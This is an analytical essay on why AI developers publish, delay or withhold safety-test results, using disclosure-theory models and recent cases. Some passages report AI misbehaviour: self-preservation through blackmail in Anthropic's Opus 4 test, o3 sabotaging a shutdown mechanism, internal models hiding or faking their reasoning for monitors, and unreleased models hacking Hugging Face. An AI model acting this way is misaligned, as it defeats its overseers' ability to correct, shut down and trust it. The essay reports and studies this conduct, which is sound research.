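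The government and Anthropic disagree about how reasonable the directive to suspend access was. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing that someone might bypass its safeguards, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including some of its competitors', could find the same flaws.

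Both sides agree that the immediate cause was the bypass. An outsider, Amazon, found it and told the government privately. Amazon's researchers could have found it even if Anthropic had left every danger score out of its own reports.

Other factors probably made officials more willing to act. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos after the government approved a list of 111, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. According to the report, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

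Anthropic's earlier publicity may have contributed too. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that officials had grown more concerned since the company warned that Mythos could find flaws for hackers to exploit. After hearing that such models were too dangerous for general release, officials might reasonably have taken even a small gap in the safeguards seriously. But Anthropic was also working with security agencies on access to Mythos, so those agencies would have known about its abilities without a public warning, and publication at most made an existing concern worse.

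### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and was limiting the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, there were about 20 partners, and the government had approved them all.

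OpenAI didn't say why the government had asked for this, but it did publish some reassuring results. GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and in tests on two web browsers it found bugs but did not build a complete working attack. The government may have disagreed with this assessment or may have wanted time to make its own. An executive order earlier that month had called for voluntary reviews of leading models before release, and OpenAI described the limited release as a temporary step while the two sides worked out the procedure.

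The request came before OpenAI published its results, so the only disclosure that could have caused it was the private briefing. The Anthropic case also began with private information, though from another company.

A developer that wants to avoid restriction therefore has more to fear from what officials learn directly than from what it puts in a system card. It could share less with the government or with outside testers, but that might anger officials. After the controls, Anthropic instead promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of significant bypasses and advance copies of its threat reports.

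These cases also expose a weakness in the argument for confidential channels. In Ding's model, the people who receive a confidential report use it only to strengthen defences. But a government that receives one may also restrict the developer that sent it. Confidentiality protects developers from rivals but not from this risk. Suppose the risk lowers a developer's expected payoff from reporting, publicly or confidentially, by 0.3. In the earlier example with both channels, the total number of reports would then fall from 310 to 235.

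Developers might respond more predictably if they knew what would lead to restriction. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) reports that the government finished its review framework in early August but declined to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

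In Wagenhofer's model, developers can hide scores just above the regulator's threshold because they know where it is. If they thought the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected cost of restriction would rise steadily with the score. With a restriction cost of 0.5 and no cost of publishing, a higher score would always be better for business even after subtracting that expected cost, so unravelling would lead developers to publish every score. Keeping the threshold unpublished loses this benefit if developers privately learn where it is and the public doesn't.

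## Choosing which tests to run

A developer that fears how regulators, rivals or the public would react to a result can skip the test, or run it so weakly that a dangerous ability doesn't show. Whistle-blowers can't leak a result that doesn't exist, and no law can make the developer publish it. The developer chooses its tests before it knows the scores, so its own opinion of the danger affects which ones it runs.

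### Weak attempts to draw out a capability

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show the full extent of an ability. They try better prompts, give the model software tools, let it make repeated attempts or train it further for the task. A test with little elicitation may miss an ability that a determined user would find.

The yes-or-no test from earlier flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Suppose a developer puts less effort into the test, and this halves both its correct and its false flags. It now flags 40% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The public again thinks that 40 of every 100 models are dangerous.

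| | Careful test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared, out of 40 | 8 | 24 |
| Safe models cleared, out of 60 | 48 | 54 |
| Chance of danger after a clear result | 14% | 31% |

If outsiders know the test was weak, they put the chance that the model is dangerous at 31% after a test that finds no danger, and the developer gains nothing on average. If they mistake it for a careful one, they put the chance at 14%, and the average pressure on the developer falls from 0.40 to 0.27. Weak elicitation therefore benefits the developer when outsiders overrate the test.

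It can also spread. If people suspect every developer of weak testing, they will put the chance of danger at 31% even after a careful test clears a model. A careful developer then gets twice as many flags as a careless one and no credit, unless it can show how thoroughly it tested. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) complain in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs are not open enough about their testing procedures, and this makes such credit hard to earn.

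### Why a better public test attracts fewer developers

Now suppose an outside organisation runs the test, so everyone sees which developers took it and how they did. Kartik and colleagues proved that if such a test is costly and developers already know something about their own models, fewer developers take the test when it is more informative.

Suppose each developer has private early evidence about its model. From that evidence it estimates the probability that the model is dangerous, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The pressure on the developer equals the public's estimate of that probability, and taking the test lowers the developer's payoff by 0.3. Developers that think their models are safer have more to gain from the test, so only those with estimates below some cutoff take it.

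Suppose the cutoff is 0.6. Before seeing any results, the public puts the danger at 0.3 for developers that take the test and at 0.8 for those that don't. The marginal developer, at exactly 0.6, joins a group of mostly safer developers by taking the test and gets credit it doesn't deserve. The more the test reveals, the more of this credit the developer expects to lose.

| How often the test is right | Pressure the marginal developer expects if it takes the test | The same, plus the cost of the test | Share of developers that take the test in the end |
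|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 0.30 | 0.60 | All |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.70 | All |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.78 | 66% |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.83 | 52% |
| Always | 0.60 | 0.90 | 40% |

The developer at 0.6 would face pressure of 0.8 if it skipped the test, so it skips a perfect test and takes one that is right 90% of the time. Once it and similar developers skip the perfect test, the untested group looks less dangerous. That makes skipping more attractive to others, until only developers below 0.4 still take the test. (The argument uses the theorem about open disagreement. The marginal developer is more worried than the public is about models whose developers take the test, so it expects evidence to bring the public up towards its own view.)

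An evaluator that improves its test therefore learns more about each model it tests but may test fewer models. In this example, developers as a group still do better with the perfect test, because average pressure over danger is 0.5 in every row and only 40% of developers pay for the test. The result holds for stable outcomes, but where the theoretical model also allows unstable outcomes, those can move the other way.

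An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to make its test worse. Kartik and colleagues show that a monopolist would choose the least informative test available. In the example, it could charge 0.5 for a test that revealed nothing, and every developer would pay, because the public would assume the worst of any developer that refused. *Test Design* reaches a more favorable conclusion about monopolists. It finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a monopolist certifier would set a higher standard than sellers would and test fewer sellers.

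### Why disagreement can encourage testing

In Che and Kartik's model, by contrast, a developer that wants the public's estimate to match the truth looks harder for evidence if it disagrees with the public.

Suppose the public expects a danger of 10 and the developer expects 8. Each side's uncertainty and the test's error now have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and everyone will see any test result. Without a test, the developer expects an average squared mismatch of 5 between the public's estimate and the true danger. Of this, 1 comes from the developer's own uncertainty and 4 from its belief that the public's estimate is 2 points too high. A test would cut the uncertainty to 0.5 and the disagreement to 1 point, leaving a mismatch of 1.5, so the test is worth 3.5 to the developer. If the developer agreed with the public, the test would cut the mismatch only from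 1 to 0.5 and would be worth 0.5.

In general, for a difference of opinion μ and a weight on the evidence ρ,

value of a public test = reduction in variance + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

The last two terms are the value of persuading the public, and they can greatly change how much effort a developer makes. Suppose that getting a usable result with probability p takes 2.5p² in effort. A developer that agrees with the public will then aim for a 10% chance, and one that is 2 points away from the public will aim for a 70% chance.

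A developer that can hide its results has a further reason to look for them, because the public is suspicious of silence. If the public thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer has a result, silence raises the public's estimate to 10.6. Having a result is then worth at least 6.5 to a developer that expects 8.

So far, the direction of the disagreement makes no difference. A developer more worried than the public wants to alarm it as much as a less worried developer wants to calm it. The direction matters if the developer also wants a milder reaction than the danger warrants. In the next table, the public expects a danger of 10 and sees every result.

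| Danger the developer expects | Estimate it wants the public to have | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The true danger | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 below the true danger | 0.5 |
| 8 | The true danger | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1 below the true danger | 5.5 |
| 12 | The true danger | 3.5 |
| 12 | 1 below the true danger | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2 below the true danger | −0.5 |

The developer in the last row would refuse even a free test. It thinks the danger is 12 but wants people to believe it is 10, and they already do. A less worried developer that wants a mild reaction has the most to gain from testing, because it expects the evidence to produce that reaction.

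This also explains why developers avoid informative tests in one model but seek evidence in the other. In both models, a developer expects evidence to bring the public closer to its own view. The marginal developer in the voluntary-testing model cares only about pressure and has hidden evidence that is worse than the public assumes, so it expects to lose if the public moves closer to its view. Che and Kartik's developer has no hidden evidence, disagrees with the public openly, and sees a better-informed public as a gain.

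A developer that makes the decision itself has no motive to persuade. In the example, a developer at 8 that could act on its own opinion would value the test at 0.5 instead of 3.5. Che and Kartik call this complacency. A company that is confident in its model and free to release it has much less reason to test hard than one that must first convince a regulator.

### When compulsory disclosure reduces testing

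Developers may test less if they must publish whatever they find. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) described this paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, in which a seller tests and discloses the results if disclosure is voluntary but may do neither if it is mandatory.

In a simple version, the danger score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, developers have no early evidence, pressure equals the score the public expects, and a test costs 0.1. Suppose first that developers may stay silent and the public doesn't expect them to test. Silence then brings pressure of 0.5. A developer that tests in secret can publish a score below 0.5 and hide a higher one, which reduces its average pressure by 0.125, more than the test costs. Once people realise that developers are testing, silence looks worse and testing becomes even more worthwhile. In the end every developer tests, and unravelling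 leads them to publish every score.

Now suppose a law makes developers publish any result they have, and they obey. The public then knows that a silent developer hasn't tested, so it expects 0.5. If a developer tests, the public's expectation is still 0.5 on average, but the developer pays 0.1 for the test, so nobody tests.

Developers prefer the second outcome because it saves them the cost of testing, but they can't achieve it without the law. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that a sender would like to commit to gathering no information but can't resist gathering it secretly when it is cheap enough, and that the receiver benefits.

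Whether developers run a more expensive test can depend on whether others expect them to. If the test cost 0.3, developers would not run it as long as nobody expected them to. But if everyone expected it, a developer without a result would face pressure of 1, and all of them would test. Developers can therefore keep running an evaluation that has become standard in system cards, even at a cost that would have kept them from introducing it.

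The possibility of leaks also discourages testing. In the example with a cost of 0.1, if hidden scores had more than a one-in-five chance of leaking, a secret test would no longer be worthwhile for a developer that nobody expected to test. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that sellers liable for harm nobody could have foreseen may test too little for the same reason, in case a whistle-blower reveals a bad result, or may test too much in secret, so that they can fix or drop a harmful product before the public notices.

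The conclusion that nobody tests under compulsory disclosure is too stark for real companies. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes firms that still test because they can set a more profitable price once they and their customers know the risk. An AI developer similarly needs test results to decide which safeguards to build. Whether a developer tests also depends on how its expectations differ from the public's. A developer that expects a score of 0.3 when the public expects 0.5 thinks a test will reduce the pressure on it by 0.2, so it pays the 0.1 for the test even if it must publish the result. A developer that expects 0.7 thinks publishing would increase the pressure, so it doesn't test. The law would then discourage testing most among the developers most worried about their own models.

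Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives customers all the bad news that firms have, but voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more, and so to reveal more good news. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the choice of rule would make no difference if firms had to compensate customers for all harm, because customers would then have no reason to care about the risk. AI developers could not meet that condition, since no company could compensate the victims of an epidemic.

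Society doesn't always lose when developers test less. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers. He distinguished information that only reveals early what a thing is worth from information that can make it worth more. A test that only moves customers from one developer to another is closer to the first kind. But society does lose something if a developer never runs a test that would have led it to strengthen its safeguards, or led others to patch their software.

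The best rule also depends on what a firm knows before it investigates. Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024), in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, looked for the rule under which the market would learn most about the social and environmental harm done by a firm's supplier. They recommend letting the firm investigate in secret and choose what to disclose if it doesn't already know about the harm, but open investigation and compulsory disclosure if it does. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports earlier findings that compulsory disclosure works perfectly when buyer and seller start with the same information, and shows that this is no longer true when the seller starts with more. But it judges rules by whether sellers investigate as much as they should, not by how much the market learns. AI developers usually know something about a model before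 formal testing begins, so a government would have to decide which of these aims it cared about more.

Polinsky and Shavell say that requiring the test as well as the disclosure would solve the problem if regulators knew exactly which tests to demand, but they doubt that regulators know enough. American bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI rule could have similar gaps. If it required a hacking test but let the developer choose the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, the developer could comply and still learn very little.

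### Avoidance, cost and haste

Developers can have innocent reasons for running weak tests. Careful elicitation takes staff and computing power, and a company racing a rival may run out of time. Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluators get too little access and time. A company might limit both because it is protecting its secrets, because it is in a hurry, or because it would rather not know what the tests would find.

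A short test can provide strong evidence if the model succeeds. In four days, AISI proved that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network. If every attempt in those four days had failed, that would have been much weaker evidence that the model couldn't do it.

The pattern of missing tests could help distinguish the explanations. A developer that wants to save money will drop expensive tests, such as laboratory trials with novices, and keep cheap ones. One that is short of time will finish some tests after the release and publish the results, good or bad. A developer that is avoiding bad news will skip even cheap tests if it expects to do badly on them, or stop trying to raise a score that is just below a threshold. Its other work may also reveal that it is avoiding bad news. If a company uses elaborate tools and repeated attempts to get the best score on a benchmark it advertises,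 but runs its biological weapons test with a single plain prompt, a lack of skill doesn't explain the weaker test.

However, Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening capability results can help a developer by suggesting that its model is powerful, and that the press and social media also reward such results. Results about propensity, meaning what a model is inclined to do, are harder to turn into a headline. Leicht gives no measurements to support this argument about incentives. If the argument is right, a developer may test thoroughly for hacking ability, which impresses customers, but make much less effort to find out whether its model would deceive them.

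## What developers have published, delayed and kept back

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company withheld a result or never ran the test, so the broadest studies of openness in AI count what companies publish.

### Counting what is public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on society. The average was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

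The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The index team changed its criteria in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the lower 2025 average isn't directly comparable with the 2024 one. Still, some companies seem to have become less open. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

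The index covers much more than danger, including training data, which only IBM described in enough detail for outsiders to replicate. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but explain little about their methods, and that only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

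Companies sometimes disclose more just because someone asks. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index used only public information. For the 2024 edition, the team asked companies to submit reports, and they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They can't have been withholding that information out of a strong fear of the public's reaction. But most of it concerned computing power, usage policies and the human labour behind training data, and companies might be less willing to release a frightening test result.

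Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, they resemble the firms in Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, which disclose just enough to keep a regulator away. The three top scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, which may reward openness more than consumers do.

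Assessments of the same company can also differ. Stanford HAI reported in December 2025 that xAI shared nothing about its models' risks. That same month, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, credited xAI with sharing more than before about how it assesses risks. Both could be right, because a company can describe how it assesses risks without publishing the results.

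### What 813 silent releases might mean

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked more narrowly for safety-test results that readers could match to a particular model. China Economic Review (2026), summarising a Reuters story in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found such results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine of the 31 had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies could have tested them privately.

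The article gives no comparable figure for American companies, and the 857 releases presumably include many small models and minor updates. We can still use the earlier theoretical models of withholding to consider what a 3.6% publication rate might mean.

In Dye's model, publishing has no cost, but people are unsure whether a result exists. If a proportion *p* of releases have a result, and danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of all releases with a published result is 1 − √(1 − *p*). For this share to equal 3.6%, *p* must be about 7%. In Verrecchia's model, every release has a result, but publishing has a fixed cost. To give the same 3.6%, that cost would have to be about 0.48, nearly half the distance between a harmless model and the most dangerous one.

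| | Few releases tested, publishing free | Every release tested, publishing costly |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with a result | 61 | 857 |
| Results published | 31 | 31 |
| Results hidden | 30 | 826 |
| Score the public should expect after silence | 0.51 | 0.52 |

So the same record is consistent with 30 hidden results or 826. The second figure requires an implausibly large cost of publishing, but many combinations in between would also fit, as would companies that never thought about publishing. In both columns, a company's silence should barely raise people's estimate of its score above the average of 0.5, because almost every company is silent.

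Organizations outside the companies do test some Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, published its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to the newsletter ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. A later issue, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, reports that the institute works with an industry alliance to get developers to take part. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Chinese rules that require incident reporting. A company that publishes little may therefore still share some information with officials.

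Outsiders can test many Chinese models without permission because the developers release the weights, the files needed to run the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026. On 8 July the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found that the model was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. A developer that releases its weights can still withhold its own test results, but in this case the public had an outside assessment 22 days after the release.

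### A late card and a missing one

In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the journalist complains that for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had done any safety testing or whether the model had dangerous capabilities. This is the doubt in Dye's model, and Google could have removed it with one sentence. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert quoted in Goldman's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025) called it "meager" and "worrisome".

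Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish a report for every significant new public release. Some argue that the promise didn't require a report on launch day. According to Stanford HAI, British lawmakers questioned Google over its public commitments. The delay therefore created some pressure on Google over secrecy.

A developer that delays publication by a few weeks can get most of the benefit of silence and still say that it published. Suppose public attention to a new model halves every week, so that seven-eighths of it falls in the first three weeks after launch. A developer with a danger score of 80 faces pressure of 80 if it publishes at launch. If people assume a silent developer's score is 60, waiting three weeks cuts the average pressure, weighted by attention, to 62.5.

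But a company that is always slow with its paperwork will publish good results late as well as bad ones. Researchers could look for deliberate delay by checking whether a company's late results are worse than its on-time ones. They might start with the 31 Chinese results, only nine of which were available by launch. One late card from Google isn't enough for such a comparison.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, although the model beat some of its existing models on programming tests. An OpenAI spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). Goldman adds that OpenAI therefore thought a card unnecessary. Outsiders again couldn't tell whether there were any results to publish.

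That August, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and shared what they found. According to Dataconomy's *Anthropic review flags misuse risks in OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4.1* (2025), Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini about as well aligned as its own models but had concerns about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

OpenAI said it left out the card because the model doesn't advance the state of the art. That is at least as good an explanation as a wish to hide this problem, since a company that wants to save effort would skip the card for such a model. OpenAI had also published a card for GPT-4o, even though that model raised the same kind of concern. And Anthropic was testing how the models behaved rather than how much harm they could do.

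Developers can decide which models their promises cover when the promises rely on words like "significant" and "frontier". A developer that waits for test results before classifying a model can exempt it because the results are bad, which it can't do if it classifies the model before testing. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.

### What Anthropic's blackmail test did to its reputation

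In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page system card for its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked inside a fictional company and learned from company emails that a newer AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer let it keep running. In another test, it reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct.

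The scenario forced the model to choose between being shut down and manipulating someone. Headlines nevertheless said that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Goldman describes a heavy backlash on social media, much of it against Anthropic for revealing the whistle-blowing, and reports that some people thought the results would make users distrust both the model and the company. The blackmail test is a large exception to Leicht's earlier argument that results about a model's inclinations are harder to turn into headlines than results about its abilities.

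Publishing a test result can hurt a developer even when the result would reassure careful readers. Suppose people who read the full report would rate the model's danger at 40, people who see only the headline would rate it at 80, and everyone would assume 50 if the developer published nothing. If more than a quarter of the public sees only the headline, publishing raises the average rating above 50. Adding an explanation to the model card doesn't reach people who never open it.

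Goldman worried that the reaction would make other companies less open. Her examples of secrecy are Google's late card and OpenAI's missing one, but both came before the Opus 4 card, so this backlash can't have caused them. The backlash didn't make Anthropic less open either. The company has since committed to regular Risk Reports, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits it with "continuous industry-leading transparency".

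Companies that publish less can get alarming headlines too. In the same month, OpenAI opened a web page on how it tests its models. Within days of that, the research firm Palisade announced that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. To find out how much bad press Anthropic's candour caused, we would have to compare the coverage it got with the coverage it would have got if an outsider had found the blackmail first.

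Goldman reports reactions but not sales, and the effect on sales would be hard to isolate. Anthropic published the test as it launched a better model, so any change in the number of customers could reflect the test, the model or both. The company was also private at the time, so it had no daily share price. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has since gone public, so researchers could now check whether its shares fall when it publishes an alarming card. They would still need to separate investors' fear of the danger from their excitement about the model's abilities.

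### Alarming results as advertising

Some critics think developers publish frightening results as marketing. Leikeji, a Chinese technology site, describes safety reporting as a competition to publish increasingly dramatic accounts. It says Google answered Anthropic's blackmail scenario with an analysis of abuse by state-backed hackers. It traces the tactic to 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet with data showing the model kept refusing harmful requests even under extreme prompts. Analysts said at the time that Anthropic was selling safety as a product feature.

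The 2024 example is weak support for the charge, because a high refusal rate is good news and any theory of disclosure predicts that a company will publish good news. The blackmail result is a better example, because it suggests a model clever enough to plot. But many of Anthropic's customers are businesses, and the test described an AI system that read a company's emails and blackmailed an employee, so an advertising department would probably have chosen a different result.

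Hacking scores fit the charge of marketing better, because a company can present them as a reason for caution while buyers read them as a recommendation. If marketing explained what developers publish, we would expect many alarming results about ability and few about unreliability, deceit or poor safeguards. Anthropic's blackmail test and OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor are both results of the second kind.

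Sincere worry can also lead a company to publish alarming results. In Che and Kartik's model, a developer that is more worried than the public publishes such results to persuade people to share its view. Before the Opus 4 launch, an Anthropic product manager told Goldman that the company was pressing other labs to become safer, and called this a "race to the top". Commercial and sincere motives would often lead to the same system card, and a company can have both. But a sincerely worried developer might hold back reassuring results, while one that was only advertising would publish them unless they made the model look weak.

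### Published results that don't support the conclusion

A developer can publish a score and still leave readers unable to judge the danger. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main criticism is that the companies publish results that often look strong, then conclude that the model isn't too dangerous, usually without explaining why. The problem is worst for biological and cyber threats. According to the article, the companies also test too weakly to draw out what their models can do, and share too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters.

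An independent analyst quoted by Transformer praised OpenAI for sharing its biology tests of o1-preview. But the analyst couldn't tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

Unravelling implies that readers should suspect an unpublished safety argument is weak. But developers have a defensible reason to withhold these arguments when they concern biology or hacking. To explain why a model that passes most of the tests still couldn't help a novice make a pathogen, for example, a developer would have to say which steps the novice would get stuck on, and that could help someone trying to make one.

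*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi) examines reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It argues that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from what a developer measured to its claim of safety, then to its safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, readers mostly have to trust the company.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, identify a more specific omission. A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to see what it is able to do, or afterwards, to see what it will do for a user who asks. They found that most companies report only one of the two. Consider three models and the share of dangerous requests that each fulfils:

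| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 15% |
| B | 15% | 15% |
| C | 90% | 90% |

A looks like B if developers publish only the second column, and like C if they publish only the first. But A would be much more dangerous to the public than B if someone stole it or got around its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o resembled C, with high dangerous capabilities and high compliance with harmful requests.

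Careful readers could apply the unravelling argument to the missing score. The developer of B would gladly publish its low score before safeguards, so a developer that reports only the 15% after safeguards probably has a model like A. But readers can infer this only if they know that a score before safeguards exists, and most people who see "15%" in a news story won't know that.

Developers withhold some material to protect their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' published tests in detail, and one company's list includes an unpublished set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Secrecy keeps the questions out of models' training data, which makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents readers from judging how hard the questions are.

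Reporting has improved in some respects. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index describes Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming as solid, with strong efforts to draw out the model's abilities. It also reports that five companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Even with longer reports, companies are still assessing their own models. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

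### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that is never released may never get one. In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The more than two dozen people she spoke to, all familiar with the debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote out false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

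The public had already seen some of what unreleased models could do. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other results. Unreleased models had also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Unlike the proofs, trouble in an internal test is not good publicity, and unlike the hack, it has no outside victim. In this case, people learned of it from anonymous staff.

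Both companies had acknowledged the general problem. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted his chief scientist's proposal for limits on the whole industry. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to allow for more security. Readers can't check these statements as they could a test result.

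Holding back dangerous models can distort the public record even if nobody means to deceive. Suppose a company's models have danger scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it releases only those below 0.8, each with an honest model card. The published cards then show an average danger of 0.4, while the models in use inside the company average 0.5. A stricter release threshold would lower the published average further, making the company's technology look safer to outsiders.

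Mills's account also undermines an assumption behind nearly all the disclosure models so far, that a developer has a single opinion of the danger. Some of her sources thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Suppose a company's executives put the chance that an AI model is dangerous at 10%, its safety researchers put it at 60%, and the public puts it at 40%. The executives are then less worried than the public, while the safety researchers are more worried.

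A company's executives and researchers could disagree about the risk and still both favour publishing the evidence. Kartik and colleagues' theorem implies that the executives should expect it to calm the public, while the researchers should expect it to cause alarm. If the executives resist, they may be less confident than they say, or they may worry more about press coverage than about the evidence itself. The researchers have less to lose from public pressure than the company does, which is one reason alarming news reaches journalists.

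The article's two dozen sources are good evidence that serious internal disagreement exists. They are weaker evidence of how common each view is, because employees who are satisfied with their company's safety work have little reason to call a reporter.

### How the cases fit the predictions

The theories make four main predictions. A developer that only wants less pressure should hide its worst results. A sincere developer that is less worried than the public should hide moderately alarming results but not extreme ones. A developer that faces a single threshold should publish labels instead of scores, and one that disagrees with the public should publish results to persuade the public.

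| Prediction | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the worst | Staff accounts of unreleased models | The blackmail test, Astra's Critical rating |
| Hide the middle | Possibly GPT-4.1's missing card | GPT-4o had a card despite similar concerns |
| Publish only labels | Safety conclusions with little explanation | Long cards full of scores |
| Publish to persuade | Alarming results from companies that call for caution | Google's late card |

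In its simplest form, the first prediction fits the record poorly. Developers have published some very alarming results, including some that nobody else was about to publish. Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos Preview is one example. The prediction could still be true of unpublished results, because a developer that published one alarming result and hid three worse ones would look candid to outsiders.

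The extreme results that developers have published fit the second prediction better, but they also fit several other explanations, including marketing and a sincere wish to warn people. Evidence that developers had hidden results that were only moderately alarming would set the second prediction apart. The closest example is GPT-4.1, a middling model that OpenAI released without a system card, between stronger models that had them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what its card would have contained.

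The third prediction is wrong if it means that developers publish only labels. Most of the critiques match a weaker form of it, in which developers publish scores without explaining how the scores led to the label. A developer might choose to do this if it wanted a reputation for openness and the freedom to decide where the threshold lies. The same thing would happen if the science were immature and nobody knew how to infer a level of danger from a score.

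Companies' public positions give some support to the last prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI warn the public about AI and publish more of their alarming results than one would expect from firms that only feared criticism. But the theory also predicts that a company confident in its model will be keen to publish. If Google was confident in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the theory doesn't explain its delay in publishing, though Google may have been disorganised or in a hurry. Every count shows large differences between companies, so one theory may describe Anthropic fairly well and fail for Meta.

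### Results that never surface

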